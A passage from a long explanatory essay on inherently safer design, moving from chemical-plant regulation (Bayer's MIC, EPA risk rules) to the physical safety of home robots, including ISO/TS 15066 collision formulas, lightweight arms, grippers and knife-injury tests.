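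A plant in Texas was already using up its MIC moments after making it, so the third option was technically possible for at least some products. But the National Research Council's committee found that no option was best on every count. The existing process exposed the community to a greater risk of a toxic release, but it produced less wastewater, which reduced the risk to local rivers. The committee did not work out the full costs because a complete analysis of even one alternative typically costs millions of dollars.

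The committee criticized how Bayer and the previous owners made the decision. The companies had reduced the stock of MIC and studied other processes, but they had never systematically applied the four strategies of inherently safer design. Whether anyone considered those strategies in a safety review depended on what the person leading it knew.

The committee recommended that the Chemical Safety Board or a similar body set up a working group to bring methods from decision theory into these assessments, but it did not recommend any of the four options. Engineers already had many indexes of inherent safety but disagreed about which to use, and the indexes often contained hidden judgments about how much each hazard matters.

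One method the committee discussed is multi-attribute utility theory. In its simplest form, analysts score each option on each attribute, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. As an invented example, suppose the existing process scores 0.2 for preventing toxic releases and 0.9 for protecting water, and an alternative scores 0.9 and 0.4. If *w* is the weight on toxic releases and 1 − *w* the weight on water, the totals are 0.9 − 0.7*w* for the existing process and 0.4 + 0.5*w* for the alternative. The alternative is better whenever *w* is above about 0.42. The method doesn't determine what *w* should be, but the company and its neighbours can use it to check whether their disagreement about *w* affects the choice.

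In 2010, Bayer agreed with EPA to phase out aldicarb, one of the main pesticides it made with MIC, and in early 2011 it planned to restart MIC production only until 2012. Residents sued in February 2011, and a judge temporarily blocked the restart. The court's independent expert examined two ways MIC might escape, a small leak and sabotage, and concluded that the risk was "very low". Four days after he delivered his report, Bayer gave up the restart anyway because it could no longer count on production in time for that year's growing season. This decision removed the hazard by ending MIC production.

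### What happened when the law required firms to consider safer designs

Contra Costa County in California, which has several oil refineries, passed an ordinance in 1998 that requires hazardous plants to consider inherently safer systems when deciding how to deal with the dangers they have found. New Jersey has a similar requirement under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act. The definitions of inherent safety in both laws come from chemical engineers' guidance.

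Federal agencies have changed their positions several times. EPA asked for comments on such a requirement in 1995, first adopted one in 2017, and repealed it in 2019. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health withdrew its support for inherently safer design in 2014. Safety+Health reports that the institute cited feedback about costs and unintended consequences.

In 2024 EPA brought the requirement back in a stronger form. The new rule requires refineries and chemical plants in the strictest of three regulatory tiers to analyse safer technologies and alternatives. By EPA's count, 662 plants must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and put at least one safety measure in place. These are plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, and plants that have had a recent reportable accident.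 The measure can be inherent, passive, or a combination of active and procedural measures that gives as much protection as a passive one, so a company can comply without reducing any hazard.

EPA proposed in February 2026 to drop all of this for existing plants. The proposal would keep only the initial analysis, which would apply to new processes in the strictest tier in every industry. After the comment period closed, the law firm Spencer Fane said in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that a final rule was expected later in the year. The 2024 requirements stand until a final rule replaces them. Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply, so there is no record yet of the requirements' effects.

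EPA argues for repeal partly on the basis of cost. It estimates that carrying out the safety measures would cost the 662 plants about $169 million a year, or $209 million with the analyses included. Accidents at those plants cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The measures would therefore have to prevent about 60% of accident costs to pay for themselves, or 75% with the analyses included, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would. However, EPA acknowledges that the accident figures leave out some kinds of damage. The figures also cover only ten years, while inherently safer design is mainly meant to limit disasters that may happen less often than that, and a single disaster on the scale of Bhopal would greatly raise the average.

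EPA also notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023 without the rule, and that most accidents with effects beyond the plant fence happened at plants outside the group of 662. But that group is only about 6% of registered plants and had 27% of those accidents, roughly six times as many per plant as the others. Some plants are in the group because they had an accident, which explains part of the difference.

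The evidence on whether these laws prevent accidents is very weak. In 2019 EPA compared places with such requirements to the country as a whole and found that their accident rates were no lower. It later decided that the New Jersey numbers, between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries, were too small to support a conclusion. In 2026 it still described the data from New Jersey and Contra Costa County as limited. No reduction in accidents has been found, but the data could not have shown even a large one. A state that would normally have ten accidents in a decade has about a 7% chance of having five or fewer by luck alone, so even a halving would be hard to distinguish from chance.

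Counting accidents is also a poor way to test inherently safer design. If the Flixborough works had held less cyclohexane, the temporary pipe would still have broken, and it would still have counted as one accident. A better test would compare how much harm each accident did, or how much dangerous material plants hold before and after a law takes effect. EPA's proposal would help a little by requiring companies with new processes to report which safer designs they considered, which they adopted and why they rejected the rest.

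The proposal's focus on new processes makes engineering sense because so much of a plant's design is fixed early. But applying the rule only to new processes would leave the most dangerous existing plants as they are, and chemical plants can operate for many decades.

### Evidence for the ranking of controls

The usual ranking of safety measures rests mainly on engineering reasoning, case histories and data about individual components. If an active system's sensor, controller and valve each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole system works about 97% of the time. The company also has to test the system throughout the life of the plant. A passive measure has fewer ways to fail, but Hendershot notes that the wall around a storage tank may crack, or the space inside it may already be full of water when the tank leaks.

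Some of the best figures are Hendershot's estimates of how often an operator will read the wrong display on a control panel. The rate is about 3 in 1,000 when similar displays sit in an array and only their labels differ. It falls to 1 in 1,000 if the designer groups them by function, and to 1 in 2,000 if lines on the panel show how the parts of the process connect. It is negligible when neighbouring displays look different. Even astronauts and test pilots make such errors at significant rates, so these figures support changing the design before relying on training.

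Inherent measures are not better in every case. The small nitration reactor and the airliner are exceptions, for different reasons. The ranking is a sensible order in which to consider measures, but it cannot replace a comparison of the actual risks.

It is a mistake to choose one level of the hierarchy of controls and stop, but a common criticism of the hierarchy is that people read it as an instruction to do so. For example, a string trimmer would eliminate a lawn mower's sharp blade, but someone with a large lawn will probably still want a mower. The mower's metal deck keeps hands and feet away from the blade, a switch stops the blade when the user lets go of the handle, and the user should still wear sturdy shoes. Each measure protects against something the others miss, such as a stone flying out from under the deck.

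The National Research Council likewise advises plants to consider all four classes of measure and warns them not to neglect other safety management just because one process is inherently safer. Hendershot turns the ranking into four questions for designers to ask in order. Can they eliminate the hazard? If not, can they reduce it? Would either change create or worsen another hazard? Which passive, active and procedural measures does the remaining risk require? By asking the third question, designers would learn that a smaller tank needs more truck deliveries, but designers in the 1930s would not have learned that CFC refrigerants damage the ozone layer.

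## Limiting the speed and mass of moving parts

Hendershot's first two questions are whether designers can eliminate a hazard and, if not, whether they can reduce it. Both are easier to answer for a moving robot arm than for most chemical processes. Designers can't eliminate the hazard, because a robot that does physical work has to move. But they can make the arm lighter, slower or softer, and a short formula shows roughly how much each change reduces the force on a person the arm hits.

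The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It allows four ways of sharing the space, but only power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch someone, and only if the force and pressure stay under a limit for each part of the body. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes how the main standard for industrial robots has since absorbed the specification. The contact limits went into the new edition unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of where the limits come from.

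The new edition applies the term "collaborative" only to an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job with particular tools, and no longer to the robot itself. This suits a factory better than a general-purpose robot, whose maker does not know its jobs in advance. ISO 10218 also covers only industrial settings, so the limits are only guidance for a home robot.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

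The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One is the robot's effective mass *mᵣ*, the mass that the arm presents to whatever it hits. The other is the effective mass *mₕ* of the body part. The spring has stiffness *k* and represents the flesh compressed between them. The robot arrives at speed *v*, and the person is still.

On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force is greatest when the spring is shortest, and at that moment the two masses are moving at the same speed. The collision conserves momentum, so this shared speed is *mᵣv* / (*mᵣ* + *mₕ*).

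The robot arrived with kinetic energy ½*mᵣv*². The two masses moving together have less than that, and the difference has gone into the spring:

½*mᵣv*² − ½(*mᵣ* + *mₕ*) × [*mᵣv* / (*mᵣ* + *mₕ*)]² = ½*mv*²

Here *m* is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses:

1/*m* = 1/*mᵣ* + 1/*mₕ*

A spring under a force *F* holds energy *F*²/2*k*. If *F* is the highest force the specification permits, the robot is at its speed limit when the two energies are equal, which gives

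*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

The specification derives the same limit by assuming that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any bounce begins.

For an adult's chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg, and permits 280 newtons in a brief contact. If the robot's effective mass is 5 kg, the reduced mass is 5 × 40 / 45 = 4.44 kg and the speed limit is 280 / √(4.44 × 25,000) = 0.84 metres per second, somewhat slower than a relaxed walk. At that speed, the collision compresses the chest by about 11 mm and transfers 1.6 joules to it, roughly the energy of a small apple after a one-metre fall.

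The same robot's speed limit falls to only 0.40 metres per second if the person has their back to a wall. The chest cannot move away, so *mₕ* is in effect infinite and the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass. The contact may also last, so the sustained limit of 140 newtons applies.

| Robot's effective mass | Speed limit if the chest can move back | Speed limit if the chest is against a wall |
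|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.79 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
| 5 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.48 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 50 kg | 0.38 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

Slowing a robot down reduces the force of a collision more than making it lighter does. Halving the speed halves the force, but halving the effective mass from 10 kg to 5 kg reduces it by only about 25% when the robot hits a chest that can move back.

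A lighter arm helps even less when it hits a light body part. The specification gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg. Cutting the robot's effective mass from 5 kg to 1 kg more than doubles the permitted speed for contact with the chest, but raises it by only about 20% for a hand that is free to move. If the hand is flat on a worktop, the arm's whole effective mass counts, and the same cut more than doubles the permitted speed.

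The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the person. Someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second into the end of a motionless 10 kg arm exceeds the chest limit by a factor of almost two, and no speed limit on the robot can prevent this. A light or padded arm would still reduce the force.

### The people the limits leave out

The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person began to feel pain. Because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, the specification doubles these values for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

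Pain normally starts well before injury, so the limits leave a healthy adult some margin. Some researchers thought the margin was too large. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reported that the German institute Fraunhofer IFF was hitting volunteers to find better limits, because stopping at the onset of pain would make robots slow and less useful. In the completed studies, the institute applied impacts with a pendulum and steady pressure with a probe to more than 100 people (Fraunhofer IFF, 2021). It used the results to calculate separate limits for brief and sustained contact on all 29 body parts, which is a better basis than doubling one limit to get the other.

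The Mainz study included no children or frail people, and the formula cannot correct for this. A child's body is lighter than an adult's and moves away more easily, so a smaller *mₕ* gives a higher speed limit. That limit would be sensible only if a child could tolerate the same force as an adult.

Children are also shorter, so an arm moving at worktop height may hit an adult's hip but a small child's face. Zanella and colleagues calculate an average speed limit for the pelvis that is about eight times the limit for the face. A speed that is acceptable for a standing adult could therefore be far too fast for a child, or for an adult bending down to the dishwasher.

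The model covers the collision only up to the moment of greatest force. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot much heavier than the body part it hits keeps most of its energy after that moment and can go on pushing the person. A heavy robot could therefore stay under the pain limit and still knock someone over, and for an old person the fall may do more harm than the collision.

Designers therefore know fairly well how fast a moving part can go before it injures healthy adults at work, but they know this much less well for the people most likely to be at home during the day.

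### Why effective mass is hard to estimate

The specification allows a simple estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is half the total mass of the moving parts, plus the mass of the load. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

The mass a person feels when pushing a hinged rod depends on the direction of the push. If a uniform rod is hinged at one end, someone who pushes the free end sideways feels only a third of the rod's mass, because the parts near the hinge barely move. Someone who pushes the free end straight towards the hinge cannot swing the rod, and feels the mass of whatever the hinge is attached to. An estimate of half the rod's mass is therefore too high for the sideways push and far too low for the push towards the hinge.

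Engineers can calculate the effective mass for any posture of a real arm. In matrix notation it is

1 / (*u*ᵀ *J* *M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*)

where *M* describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint, *J* converts joint movements into movement at the point of contact, and *u* is the direction of the blow. The calculation needs accurate values for all of these, and a robot that has just picked up an unfamiliar object may not have them.

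Zanella and colleagues applied both methods to the Franka Panda, a common research arm, without a gripper or load. The shortcut gives an effective mass of 5.5 kg. For the full calculation, they found the effective mass at points 5 cm apart throughout the arm's reach, in 20 directions at each point. For a blow to the back or abdomen, the speed limit from the shortcut was 57% of the average limit from the full calculation. A factory that uses the shortcut therefore often runs the arm slower than safety requires. In postures where the true effective mass is higher than 5.5 kg, the shortcut lets the arm move too fast.

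The error could be much larger for a robot that moves around. If it drives forward with a straight arm out in front, the arm's joints cannot give way in that direction, and anyone it hits is struck with much of the whole robot's mass behind the arm. Bending the elbow would help, and an arm with a spare joint can often move its elbow to a safer position while keeping its hand in the same place.

### The cost in speed

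Manufacturers can adjust the speed limit continually, using sensors that track which part of a person is near the arm and whether there is a wall or worktop behind that part. Or they can set one limit for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues compare the results of the two methods for the Panda. The middle column of the table shows the results if the person can move away and the robot's controller has the right effective mass for each posture. The last column shows the results when allowing for a pinned body part and using the shortcut.

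| Body part | Average limit with full information | Limit for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Abdomen | 1.74 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Lower arm or wrist | 1.69 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Lower leg | 0.83 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit must keep to the limit for the face, 0.10 metres per second, everywhere. This is about a seventeenth of the highest limit for the abdomen. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial installations lack the sensors to tell which part of the body is at risk, partly because the technology is immature and partly because smaller companies prefer simple, cheap systems.

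They recommend better sensing because it recovers most of the lost speed. But sensing is an active measure, so the arm slows down only if the sensors detect someone.

Speed may be easier to give up in a home than in a factory. If a robot unloads 40 items from a dishwasher and its hand travels 60 cm each way for each item, the travel takes about 28 seconds at 1.74 metres per second and eight minutes at 0.10 metres per second. A factory could not accept a delay on that scale at every workstation, but most families would hardly notice it, especially if the robot worked while they were asleep or out. Low speed is also more important in a home because the people there are more fragile.

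Driving a nail, whisking egg whites and shaking out a duvet all require moving faster than 10 cm per second. A household robot with a low fixed speed limit would have to leave these jobs to people or use a machine made for the purpose, such as an electric whisk.

### Lighter and more flexible arms

An ordinary robot arm has a motor of around 2 kg at each joint, so the shoulder has to move the motors at the elbow and wrist, and the elbow has to move the one at the wrist. Designers can remove much of this moving mass by putting the motors nearer the base. They can also use lighter materials for the links, the rigid parts between the joints.

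*Design of a low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes ARMADA, a two-armed research robot that uses both methods and costs $6,100 to build. Four of each arm's six motors sit at the base, and rods carry the movement of one of these motors to the elbow. Most of the links are 3D-printed plastic. The moving part of each arm weighs 1.09 kg without the gripper. One drawback of the light design is that the other two motors, at the elbow and wrist, are small and weak.

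ARMADA also uses gears with a ratio of only 10 to 1, whereas many robots that work near people use about 100 to 1 so that a small motor can lift a large weight. In a collision, the person has to turn the motor backwards through the gears, and the motor's resistance to acceleration increases with the square of the gear ratio. The same motor therefore resists 100 times as much through 100-to-1 gears as through ARMADA's. An arm with low gearing gives way when someone pushes it, but it needs bigger motors to lift the same load.

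Tendon drives go further by keeping the motors in the body and pulling on the joints with cables. The arm can then be very light, but the cables wear, and a hard blow can loosen them. Elastic joints have a spring between the motor and the link, so the link can stop against a person before the motor does. But the springs let the arm vibrate, make it harder to simulate, and store energy.

Kim and colleagues compare ARMADA with other arms. LIMS uses tendons for all its joints, and an arm by Quigley and colleagues combines tendons with elastic joints. BLUE has low gearing like ARMADA but is heavier. Repeatability is how far an arm misses when it returns to the same point, so a smaller number is better.

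| Arm | Moving mass | Top speed | Payload | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMADA | 1.09 kg | 6.16 m/s | 2.5 kg | 2.6 mm |
| LIMS | 2.24 kg | 5.35 m/s | 3 kg | 0.43 mm |
| Quigley's arm | 2 kg | 1.5 m/s | 2 kg | 3 mm |
| BLUE | 8.7 kg | 2.1 m/s | 2 kg | 3.7 mm |
| Franka Panda | 18 kg | 1.7 m/s | 3 kg | 0.1 mm |
| KUKA iiwa 7 | 22.3 kg | 3.2 m/s | 7 kg | 0.1 mm |

The 18 kg figure for the Panda appears to include stationary parts, since Zanella and colleagues' shortcut figure implies a moving mass of about 11 kg. Even so, ARMADA has about a tenth of the Panda's moving mass and can carry most of the Panda's payload.

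The light arms are less precise than the two commercial ones, but LIMS comes fairly close, so much of ARMADA's imprecision may come from cheap parts and plastic links rather than lightness. An error of 2.6 mm hardly matters for putting plates in a cupboard but would matter for plugging in a phone charger. A robot that watches its own hand through a camera can correct some of the error as it moves.

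The plastic also leaves little strength to spare. Kim and colleagues calculate that a 2.5 kg load produces a stress of 49.8 megapascals at the wrist, and the plastic breaks at 61. That margin may be acceptable in a laboratory, but it is less so in a kitchen, where an arm that snaps drops whatever it is carrying. When the researchers replaced the plastic with aluminium at the elbow, the arm bent about a fifth less under a sideways load, but the moving mass rose by 13%.

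### How hard ARMADA hits

Kim and colleagues also drove the ARMADA arm into a force gauge eight times near its top speed and recorded an average of 50.5 newtons. They estimate that a human palm strike at a similar speed produces about 575 newtons, and conclude that the robot "can operate safely even at its maximum speed".

The measurement is hard to reconcile with the speed. Half of the arm's moving mass is about 0.55 kg, which at 6 metres per second has about 10 joules of kinetic energy. A steady force of 50 newtons would have to act over 20 cm to absorb that energy. A chest compresses by about a centimetre before the force reaches the limit, so the force on a person would have to be much greater.

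The contact formula predicts a peak of about 700 newtons on an adult's chest, two and a half times the limit for a brief contact. Kim and colleagues calculated the figure for the palm strike from the hand's mass, its speed and a contact time of 13 milliseconds. The same calculation for ARMADA gives around 250 newtons, also far above the reading of 50.5 newtons. The gauge may have been too slow to record a very short peak, or something in the set-up may have given way. The reading is therefore poor evidence that the arm is safe at full speed.

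ARMADA is still much safer than a heavy arm at the same speed. For a blow to the chest, the formula permits ARMADA to move at about 2 metres per second with its 290-gram gripper attached, compared with about 0.8 for a Panda carrying the same gripper. But ARMADA loses much of this advantage when it picks something up.

| Load in the gripper | ARMADA's speed limit | Panda's speed limit |
|---|---|---|
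| Nothing | 1.96 m/s | 0.79 m/s |
| 2.5 kg | 1.01 m/s | 0.67 m/s |

The empty ARMADA arm can move two and a half times as fast as the Panda, but with a full load it can move only one and a half times as fast, because most of the moving mass is then the load, such as a full saucepan, which the arm's designer cannot make lighter. These figures apply to broad, blunt contact, and the limits are lower for anything with a small contact area.

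Kim and colleagues built ARMADA for fast work, and their tests include a clear case of an inseparable hazard. With a hammer, the arm drove a nail 20 mm into a board in an average of 10 strikes, while 14 human volunteers needed an average of 13. Although the arm's moving parts weigh only about as much as a bag of sugar, an arm that hammers as well as a person can injure someone as badly as a person with a hammer can.

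ARMADA's low weight also limited what it could do with heavier objects. At high speed, it snatched four light objects from a table in all 40 attempts but dropped a 560-gram tumbler in all ten, though it can lift more than four times that weight slowly.

### Padding and NEO

Padding, a passive measure, leaves the arm's mass and speed unchanged but reduces the force of any given blow. In the formula, it acts as a second spring in line with the flesh. The combined stiffness is lower than that of either spring alone:

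1/*k* = 1/*k* (body) + 1/*k* (padding)

Padding helps most where the body is hard. The specification gives the face a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, three times that of the chest. A pad as soft as the chest would cut the combined stiffness at the face to a quarter and double the permitted speed, from 0.15 to 0.30 metres per second for an arm like the Panda. At the chest, the same pad would raise the limit by about 40%. The pad has to be thick enough to keep compressing until the arm stops, which for the chest would mean compressing by 11 mm.

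A padded sleeve does not limit what a robot's arm can do by much, but thick padding on the fingertips would make the robot clumsy. The robot also cannot pad most of the objects it holds.

The American-Norwegian company 1X has combined several of these measures in NEO, a humanoid for the home. When it opened orders in October 2025, 1X said that NEO weighs about 30 kg, uses tendons to move its joints, and has a soft polymer body under a knitted suit.

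NEO's low total weight helps only a little when the robot walks into someone. If a robot's whole mass acted on an adult's chest, the formula would limit its speed to 0.43 metres per second if it weighed 30 kg and 0.36 if it weighed 60 kg, both well below walking pace. NEO's soft covering and light arms probably do more to reduce the force of ordinary collisions, while its low weight matters more if it falls on someone.

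### The lawsuit over Figure's robots

Figure AI, a Californian company that also wants to put humanoids in homes, is in a legal dispute about how hard its robots can hit. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly, then fired him days after he raised safety concerns.

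The blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'* describes the complaint in detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the company's Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, left a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missed an employee. He claims that managers blocked several safety measures because these would have made the robot look less impressive to investors.

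Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his allegations in court. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, notes that, by his account, the company cited a "change in direction" at the time. No trial had tested any of the claims by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

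The alleged force would not be surprising for a fast arm of ordinary weight. An arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg reaches the limit for the face at 0.15 metres per second. Force in the model is proportional to speed, so the same arm would reach 20 times the limit at 3 metres per second, which is within the range of the KUKA arm in the table above. The model is only rough at such high forces, because it treats the face as a spring and a real face stops behaving like one. For the safety of people near the robots, it matters more whether Figure allowed the robots to move that fast around people, and what would have stopped the robots.

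If Gruendel's claim about investors is true, slow robots with small payloads have a disadvantage that the engineering figures don't measure. They make dull demonstration videos, and a company that needs to raise money may value an impressive video more than its future customers would.

### Strength without speed

Limits on speed and mass reduce the force of an impact, but the force of a slow squeeze depends on the strength of the motors. An arm moving at one centimetre per second can still crush someone against a wall if its motors keep pushing.

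Designers could choose motors too weak to exceed the limits for sustained contact, but this restricts what the robot can lift. An arm that can lift 15 kg can push upwards with about 150 newtons, which is more than the sustained limit of 140 newtons for the chest. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, which is enough to lift less than 7 kg. Safe payloads are lower than these figures suggest, because in some postures an arm can push harder than it can lift.

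ARMADA's 2.5 kg payload is well below both figures, as is the weight of most things in a kitchen. A robot with arms that strong could wash dishes, fold laundry and put away most of the shopping, but it could not lift a full cast-iron casserole or a heavy suitcase. 1X says NEO can lift about 70 kg, which takes almost 700 newtons between its two arms, so it is strong enough to hurt someone despite its light, soft body. A stronger robot has to sense the force it is applying and stop in time, which is an active measure.

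Some jobs require large forces on a person's body. A robot that helps an adult out of bed may have to support several hundred newtons of their weight, so a force limit low enough to rule out a dangerous squeeze would also prevent the robot from doing the job. The robot can spread the force over a large area, as a human carer would. Zanella and colleagues point out that existing standards give little attention to prolonged contact of this kind, where the danger is strain or repeated pressure rather than a blow.

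## Grippers, tools and the objects a robot holds

A robot lifting someone out of bed can spread its force over a large area of the body. Many of the objects a robot holds, such as a knife, a fork or the corner of a baking tray, instead concentrate the force on a tiny patch of skin. An arm that is harmless with an empty hand can therefore cause a deep wound when it holds one of them. Padding on the arm does not prevent this, because the object reaches the person first.

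The manufacturer of a general-purpose robot can choose the gripper's squeezing force, the shape and material of its fingers, and the tools that come with the robot, but not the objects in its customers' kitchens.

### How a gripper holds things

Most grippers rely on friction. Two fingers press on opposite sides of an object, each with a normal force *N*, at right angles to the surface. Each finger can then support a weight of up to *μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. The coefficient depends on both materials, and is roughly 0.4 for hard plastic on glass but can exceed 1 for soft rubber on clean, dry glass.

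Two fingers holding a mass *m* against gravity *g* therefore need a combined friction of at least *mg*. Designers multiply this by a safety factor *s* to allow for wet surfaces and jerky movements, so each finger has to press with

*N* = *smg* / 2*μ*

The formula does not include contact area, so in this simple model a wide fingertip and a narrow one grip equally well. The wide one spreads the force over more skin if it closes on someone's hand. A force of 25 newtons produces a pressure of 12.5 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 2 cm², and 250 through a steel corner of 0.1 cm². Designers can therefore widen the fingertips for safety without losing grip, although the robot will then struggle to pick up a coin or reach between two plates.

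### Three tasks compared with the limit for a hand

The main danger from the gripper itself is trapping someone's hand. ISO/TS 15066 permits a sustained force of up to 140 newtons on a hand and a sustained pressure of up to 190 newtons per square centimetre on the back of the hand, which has the lowest pressure limit of any part of the hand. A cautious designer would aim lower for a house with a baby. The calculations below use round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

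A two-fingered gripper needs about 25 newtons per finger to lift a 1 kg jar, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a safety factor of 2. This is less than a fifth of the limit. A gripper that cannot squeeze harder than 60 newtons could lift the jar easily and would stay well below the limit if it closed on a hand.

Opening a stuck lid takes a force closer to the limit. Suppose the lid has a radius *r* of 3.5 cm and takes a torque, or twisting force, of 4 newton metres to turn. Two fingers, each pressing with force *N*, can apply a torque of 2*μNr*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to press with 114 newtons, which is just under the limit. But the fingers are about to slip at that force, and applying the jar's safety factor of 2 would raise it to 229 newtons, which is over the limit.

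Rubber fingertips with a friction coefficient of 1 would bring it back down to 114, including the safety factor. A long-handled lid wrench would reduce it much further. The lid therefore looks like an inseparable hazard only if the designer has already chosen hard fingertips and no tools.

Cutting food is different because it works by pressure. *Dexterous Robotic Cutting Based on Fracture Mechanics and Force Control* (Mu, Xue and Jia) treats it as controlled fracture, in which the knife must overcome both the food's toughness and the friction against the blade. Suppose a knife presses on a carrot with only 10 newtons, about the weight of the jar, along 5 cm of its edge, which is 0.02 mm wide and not especially sharp. The contact area is 0.01 cm², so the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than five times the limit for the back of a hand.

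| Task | What it needs | Limit for a hand | Can a limit allow the task and prevent injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a 1 kg jar | 25 N per finger | 140 N | Yes, easily |
| Turn a stuck lid | 114 N per finger, or 229 N with a safety factor of 2 | 140 N | Only with better friction or a tool |
| Cut a carrot | 1,000 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² | No |

A sharper knife cuts with less force but still needs high pressure at its edge. Raw meat is so similar to the tissue of a hand that a robot able to slice a chop can also slice a finger.

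A few other materials are exceptions. The oscillating saw that doctors use to remove casts cuts rigid plaster, but soft skin mostly moves back and forth with the blade. Even this saw sometimes burns or cuts patients, and it would not work on a tomato. A robot could cut soft foods such as butter or bananas with a blunt plastic knife.

### How an edge changes the speed limit

In the ISO/TS 15066 contact formula, the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force. For a small contact area, that force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area, so doubling the area doubles the permitted speed, as Zanella and colleagues point out. The table shows the results for an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg that hits the back of a hand. The specification gives the hand a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, and the middle column uses the doubled limits for brief contact.

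| Contact area | Speed limit if the hand can move away | Speed limit if the hand is against a worktop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (blunt fingertip) | 1,400 mm/s | 230 mm/s |
| 0.1 cm² (narrow metal edge) | 190 mm/s | 31 mm/s |
| 0.01 cm² (blade) | 19 mm/s | 3 mm/s |

The force limit is the stricter one in the first row, but the pressure limit is stricter for contact areas below about 0.74 cm². At 3 mm per second, a robot would take more than a minute to move a knife across a 20 cm chopping board.

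Even that speed would not make the knife safe. Once a blade has pierced the skin, flesh no longer behaves like the spring in the formula, and the blade can go much deeper with little extra force. A strong motor moving at 3 mm per second could push a knife in a centimetre in a little over three seconds. The pressure limits also come from tests with a blunt probe, so applying them to a blade means extrapolating far beyond the data.

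Force limits for blunt contact do not prevent stabbing either. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger's *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* cites tests with several knives in which a stab wound took an average of 76.5 newtons on bare skin and 173.2 newtons through three layers of clothing. An arm that never pushes harder than 140 newtons would comply with the sustained force limit for the chest, yet it could easily push a knife through bare skin.

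### Stabbing tests with a lightweight arm

Sami Haddadin's group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested what happens when a robot hits soft tissue with household tools. According to PhysOrg's *Researchers study knife-wielding robots (w/ Video)* (2010), the group programmed the DLR Lightweight Robot III, a 14 kg arm with force-sensitive joints, to stab and cut a leg of pork and a lump of silicone at different speeds.

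In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) tested a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. They glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that no flexibility in the handle would soften the blow. In one test, the arm moved the kitchen knife towards a point 8 cm inside the silicone at 0.25 metres per second, the speed an international standard then recommended for robots working beside people. When the robot did not react to the collision, the blade went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 newtons.

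PhysOrg reports that with collision detection off, some of the wounds in the pork were deep enough to kill a person. With detection on, the robot arm's joint sensors detected unexpected resistance and the arm reacted, which made the cuts shallower and sometimes prevented them. The group also ran a few tests on Haddadin's own arm with detection on.

Collision detection can help more with a stab than with a blunt blow because a stab takes longer. By the contact formula, a 5 kg arm reaches its peak force on a free hand about four milliseconds after touching it. Haddadin and colleagues found that no detection system reacted quickly enough to soften a fast, rigid impact. A blade moving at 0.25 metres per second takes at least 140 milliseconds to travel 35 mm, which leaves time to stop it.

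In a blog post for the gripper maker Robotiq, *Are You Still Doubting Collaborative Robot Safety???*, Bélanger-Barrette (2015) describes a DLR video of stabs at 0.64 metres per second, which left very shallow wounds or none when detection was used. He concludes that with the right force threshold, even a sharp tool cannot penetrate soft tissue. PhysOrg's account does not support such a strong conclusion, since detection prevented only some of the cuts. He also names a different arm and a different meat than PhysOrg does, so his details are less reliable.

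A bigger problem is that any contact in these tests was unexpected, so the arm could treat all resistance as a collision. A robot slicing a carrot meets resistance on every stroke. If its threshold is low enough to stop the knife at a finger, it will probably stop at the carrot too. Collision detection is therefore most useful while a robot is carrying a knife across the kitchen. While cutting, the robot needs another way to tell food from fingers, such as a camera.

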